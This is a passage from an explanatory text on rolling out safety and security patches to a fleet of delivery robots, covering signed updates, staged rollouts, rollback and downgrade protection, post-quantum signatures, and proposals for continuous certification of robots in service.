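The Machinery Regulation avoids that mistake by basing its test on the effect of a change. But a change counts only if it requires new protective measures, so some serious changes don't lead to a new assessment. The test would work better for learned components if a measured increase in the number of people the robot fails to detect were enough to require a new assessment, whatever the remedy. The five-year record helps inspectors find such updates afterwards, but it gives only a version number and a date. Inspectors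 also need the manufacturer's impact analysis and test results to find out what the new version does differently.

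## Releasing an update and keeping the safety case current

After the Bluetooth fix passes its tests, the delivery robot's manufacturer still has to install it on 1,000 robots in other people's buildings. These robots differ from the test robots in small ways, such as a replaced camera or an ageing battery, so some faults will appear only after release. The manufacturer can limit the harm by updating a few robots first and preparing a way to restore the previous software.

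### Signing the update and checking each robot

The manufacturer first signs the update. A program computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Every robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails and the robot rejects the update.

A signature proves where a file came from but not that it is safe, so whoever signs an update should first check that its hash matches the one in the test records. Otherwise the manufacturer could sign a file that differs from the one its engineers tested, for example because somebody rebuilt it with another compiler.

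A genuine update can still be wrong for a particular robot. *Physical AI* describes a release for robots that open vials. Its manifest lists the model's parameters, the image processing, the units of the movement commands, the controller settings, the firmware and the supported hardware. Engineers validate these together. If a new model gives distances in millimetres and the old controller reads them as centimetres, the arm moves ten times too far. The manifest also ties each robot to its own calibration, because two cameras of the same type rarely sit at exactly the same angle.

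The delivery robot should compare the manifest with its own parts and reject an update if, for example, nobody has tested the detector with the robot's camera.

### Installing it on a first group

The robot should install the update only in its charging bay, with the brakes on, no parcel on board and enough charge for both the update and a recovery. UN Regulation 156 sets similar conditions for cars. The safety controller should confirm that the robot is still, since an attacker may control the main computer.

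If there is enough storage, the installer writes the new version beside the old one and restarts the robot. If the robot fails to start properly, it returns to the old version automatically. Before going back to work, the robot checks the hashes of the installed files and drives slowly towards a padded post to confirm that it stops.

A first group of 50 robots should cover every hardware version and several kinds of building. *Physical AI* recommends setting the acceptance criteria beforehand and supervising such a group while other robots stay on the previous release for comparison. The trial should include repeated work with warm motors, because some faults don't appear in a short test that starts with cold motors.

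For the Bluetooth fix, the manufacturer could stop the release if any of these things happens:

- A robot hits somebody, or an order to slow down takes effect later than the permitted 200 milliseconds.
- The updated robots brake for obstacles clearly more often than comparable robots on the old version.
- Two or more robots fail to start after the update or stop reporting.

A robot that sends no data should count as a failure until someone finds out why. Otherwise the results could miss the worst faults, because the robots that have them don't report.

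### What the first group can reveal

Fifty robots working 20 hours a day log 7,000 hours in seven days. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of such failures is below about one in 2,300 hours. Showing a rate below one per million hours would take the same robots more than eight years without a dangerous failure.

The group is much better at revealing common faults. The table assumes that failures occur independently and that somebody notices each one.

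| True rate of a fault | Chance that the first group shows it within a week | Frequency if all 1,000 robots have the update |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 20 a day |
| One in 10,000 hours | 50% | 2 a day |
| One in 100,000 hours | 7% | One every 5 days |
| One in a million hours | 0.7% | One every 50 days |

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours has an even chance of not appearing in the first group of robots to get the update, and would then occur twice a day across the fleet. The manufacturer therefore has to keep monitoring the robots for faults after the wider release.

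Frequent events provide more information. Suppose robots on the old version brake for an obstacle twice in every 100 hours. The first group should brake about 140 times in the week, and the count would usually fall between 117 and 163 by chance alone. If it reached 200, the engineers would have good reason to stop the rollout, even if nobody had been hurt.

*Physical AI* also recommends separating results by configuration, because the average can improve even when one version of the hardware has a fault. If only five of the 50 robots have the older camera, they log 700 hours, which is only enough to show that the rate on those robots is below about one in 230 hours.

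Waiting a week leaves the other 950 robots with a known flaw and uses up the one-week target for the patch. The manufacturer can get the same 7,000 hours in two days by running the update on 50 robots on the first day and 300 on the second. This faster schedule exposes more people to a bad update and would miss a program that takes four days to fill the memory. For a Bluetooth fix, it seems reasonable if the engineers have already run the new version for several days on test robots. If Bluetooth is switched off across the fleet, the manufacturer could also wait the full week.

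### Going back without reopening the flaw

If the patch for the Bluetooth flaw slows the detector on robots with the older camera, reinstalling the previous version would remove the delay but bring back the flaw. By then, attackers could have studied the patch to learn how the flaw works.

An attacker can also reinstall an old version, which is called a downgrade attack. The old file still has a valid signature because the manufacturer signed it when it was new. To prevent this, manufacturers give each release a security number and store the lowest acceptable number in a hardware counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 8, the robot refuses a release numbered 7, whoever sends it.

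That counter also stops the manufacturer from going back to the old version. One solution is to leave the counter unchanged until the first group has finished. Robots that return to the old version in the meantime need their compensating measures again, with Bluetooth off and the speed held at 0.6 metres per second.

Once the counter has gone up, the manufacturer needs a new release that behaves like the old one without its flaw. For the delivery robot, this could be the previous software with the Bluetooth service removed. Engineers should test and sign this fallback before the main release, because they won't have time during an incident. They also have to check that the fallback can read any settings the newer version has saved.

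Going back is easier with the person detector, because a robot in slow mode doesn't rely on it.

*Physical AI* adds that firmware that can't be rolled back needs a tested recovery image or repair procedure. After restoring the old configuration, staff should check the calibration and run a physical test before returning the robot to service. Restoring the software doesn't undo what has already happened, such as a spilled sample.

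### Attacks on the update channel

An attacker who controls the update channel can reach all 1,000 robots overnight, including those with Bluetooth switched off.

Signatures protect against a hijacked server, but not against an attacker inside the manufacturer's build process. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a network management product made by SolarWinds. The company then signed and distributed the altered software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A robot maker can reduce this risk by building each update on two separate computers and comparing the hashes, and by keeping the signing key in an offline device that two people have to unlock. It can also name the first group of robots in the signed manifest, so that an attacker who takes over the server can't send the update to the whole fleet at once.

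Attackers may also block updates to keep a flaw unpatched. The server can counter this by sending each robot a signed daily message with the newest version number. If the messages stop for several days, the robot alerts the building's staff.

A robot that stays in service for ten years will probably also need a new signature method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but are moving their own systems to post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies had also found no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes the NSA's migration advice as mainly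 for operators of the government's most sensitive networks and their contractors. Parts of it still suit robots. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the NSA warns that firmware signatures may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and recommends leaving spare memory and processing power for new algorithms. Replacements for signatures are also behind those for key exchange, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026).

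Changing the signature method means changing the robot's start-up code, which checks everything that loads after it. Some manufacturers store this code in memory that nobody can rewrite, so the only way to change it is to replace the circuit board. If the code is rewritable, the manufacturer has to update it while the old signatures are still trustworthy, because the robot uses the old method to check the update that contains the new one. Once attackers can forge old signatures, the robot can't distinguish the manufacturer's update from an attacker's.

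A robot may not have enough space for post-quantum signatures. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. If the safety controller also checks signatures, switching to ML-DSA changes the safety firmware, and engineers have to repeat all the stop tests. A mistake in the start-up code can leave a robot unable to start until a technician repairs it.

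### Proposals for continuing evidence

After the release, the manufacturer adds the new version's hash, impact analysis and test results to the safety case, along with data from the first group of robots to receive the update. While the fleet runs two versions, the safety case has to cover both. The manufacturer also has to track robots that were switched off during the release and still have the old software.

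These records change only when the manufacturer changes something, but a robot can become less safe without any update. Somebody may publish an exploit, or the building's owner may install glass doors that confuse the cameras. Several proposals would therefore supplement or replace the one-time certificate with evidence from robots in service.

#### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. Engineers identify the uncertain claims in a safety case, monitor data relevant to them, analyse whether the claims still hold, and respond if they don't. For the delivery robot, one such claim might be that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. The data could include every time somebody entered the scanner's zone while the detector reported nobody nearby.

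When a part is patched, software would follow the links from that part to the claims that depend on it. The Bluetooth fix would leave the evidence about the detector's accuracy in place. If the detector were retrained, the software would mark that evidence as out of date until the engineers had tested the new model. This is an impact analysis with better records, and it works only if the links are complete. If nobody had listed a shared encryption library, the software would miss the claims affected by a change to it.

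The 2015 paper was a four-page research proposal, not a trial. UN Regulation 185 on automated driving takes a similar approach, but it isn't in force yet.

#### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. Its safety performance indicators are measurements with limits, each linked to a claim in the safety case. For the delivery robot, one indicator could be the share of slow-down commands that need more than 200 milliseconds to take effect. If that share exceeds its limit, the claim is wrong as it stands, and the manufacturer has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. Average delivery time wouldn't qualify, because no safety claim depends on it.

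The manufacturer keeps tracking the indicators after it installs a patch, but it should count the results for each version separately. Otherwise months of good data from the old version could hide a fault in the new one. The Bluetooth fix might also need its own indicator, such as the longest run time of the new length check.

Developers of driverless vehicles already use UL 4600, so its indicators have been used more in practice than the other proposals here. The standard lets the manufacturer choose the indicators and limits, so a company could choose ones it is sure to meet. An assessor therefore has to examine the limits as well as the results.

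#### Distance from a certified baseline

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose measuring how far a robot has moved from the state in which an assessor certified it:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B).

B is the certified region, the set of states that the assessment covers, and S(t) is the robot's observed state at time t. The distance Δ is zero inside the region and grows as the state moves away from it. If the certificate allows the detector up to 80 milliseconds per image, a time of 76 milliseconds gives a distance of zero and a time of 83 gives a distance of 3.

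Eide and Holt measure changes in the model, its capabilities, the robot's surroundings and its performance at work. They treat the surroundings differently from the rest. A robot certified for offices may behave exactly as before when it starts working in a nursery, but the old baseline no longer applies. The robot must then be reassessed, or the conditions in which it may work must be revised.

The system checks a patch by comparing the new version's hash and update record with what the assessor approved. The hash can confirm that the robot has an approved version, but not whether a changed version is better or worse. For models that change often, the system uses a set of changes approved in advance, like the FDA's change control plans. After recertification, the new version becomes the baseline, and the new tests include every confirmed failure that led to the reassessment.

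The scheme automatically reduces the robot's permissions when the robot exceeds a limit, but a person must approve any extension of them. Withdrawing permission doesn't have to cut the power, because a robot lifting a patient must first put the patient down safely.

A single bad capability score doesn't count until someone confirms it, either by observing it again or by showing that the measurement was sound. Engineers should rely on the second method for rare faults, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would take about 500 days on average to recur on the same delivery robot.

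Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme on a real or simulated robot, and they propose no specific limits for any type of robot. They also concede that Δ can't be measured as a single number, since there is no agreed way to add milliseconds to missed people. In practice it would be a set of separate alarms, so the formula adds little to UL 4600's indicators. Their rule for changed surroundings is more useful, because most patch procedures would miss such changes.

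#### Conformity as a maintained state

Mayoral-Vilches starts from security, where better attack tools can make an assessed robot easy to attack within a week. This doesn't trigger a new assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody has modified the product.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes that a certificate confirm that the product is under continuous defence. An AI agent, supervised by people, would keep attacking the manufacturer's product with current methods and report any vulnerabilities to the engineers to fix. Regulators would maintain a description of what attackers can do and reopen assessments when those capabilities changed substantially. Some of the other recommendations, such as accepting automated defence as a way to meet the duty to handle vulnerabilities, need only new guidance.

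Under this proposal, patching is part of how a product keeps its certificate. That works well for the Bluetooth fix, but the paper doesn't explain how safety testing would keep up with the patches. If an agent found a new way to hide people from the detector every week, the detector would need retraining much more often than the manufacturer could test the results. The manufacturer would then use continuous attack mainly to decide when to put its robots in slow mode.

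The defender trial on the humanoid and the lawn mower tested whether software could block an attacker. It didn't test the certification scheme, and no assessor had to decide whether either robot still conformed after an update.

### Objections to continuous certification

Monitoring can miss the failures that matter most. When the detector fails to detect a person in a doorway, its run time, confidence and message rate can all look normal. Evidence from monitoring can therefore supplement pre-release tests, but it can't replace them.

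When faults are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has a dangerous fault on a given day, and a monitor detects 99% of faulty robots but raises an alarm on 1% of healthy ones. It would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Because of this problem, Eide and Holt reserve mild responses for uncertain alarms. The delivery robot, for example, could drive at 0.6 metres per second until an engineer has looked at the data.

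An attacker could also forge the monitoring system's readings to stop the fleet or hide a real fault. Eide and Holt call for redundant monitors that check one another, but these add more software that needs patches.

Assessors now examine a named version, and after an accident an investigator can establish whether the robot was running it. If a certificate instead covered any version that stays within certain limits, the assessor would have to judge the limits, the monitors and the manufacturer's right to change them. A manufacturer under pressure could widen a limit instead of fixing a fault. Keeping a fixed, signed version for every release would avoid much of this difficulty, and monitoring would be used to decide when that version's approval should lapse. The assessor would also need to approve any change to the limits.

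Some of the proposals come from people who would profit from them. Eide and Holt declare that their company, Wybe Labs, develops governance tools for autonomous systems. Mayoral-Vilches works for the maker of the defender in the trial, and a rule that recognised automated defence would help sell it. Their arguments may still be right, and it is hard to dispute that security can decline without a change to the product. But regulators shouldn't require such tools until an independent laboratory has tested them. The laboratory could, for example, install a mixture of good and deliberately faulty updates on real robots and count how many of the faulty ones the monitors detect.
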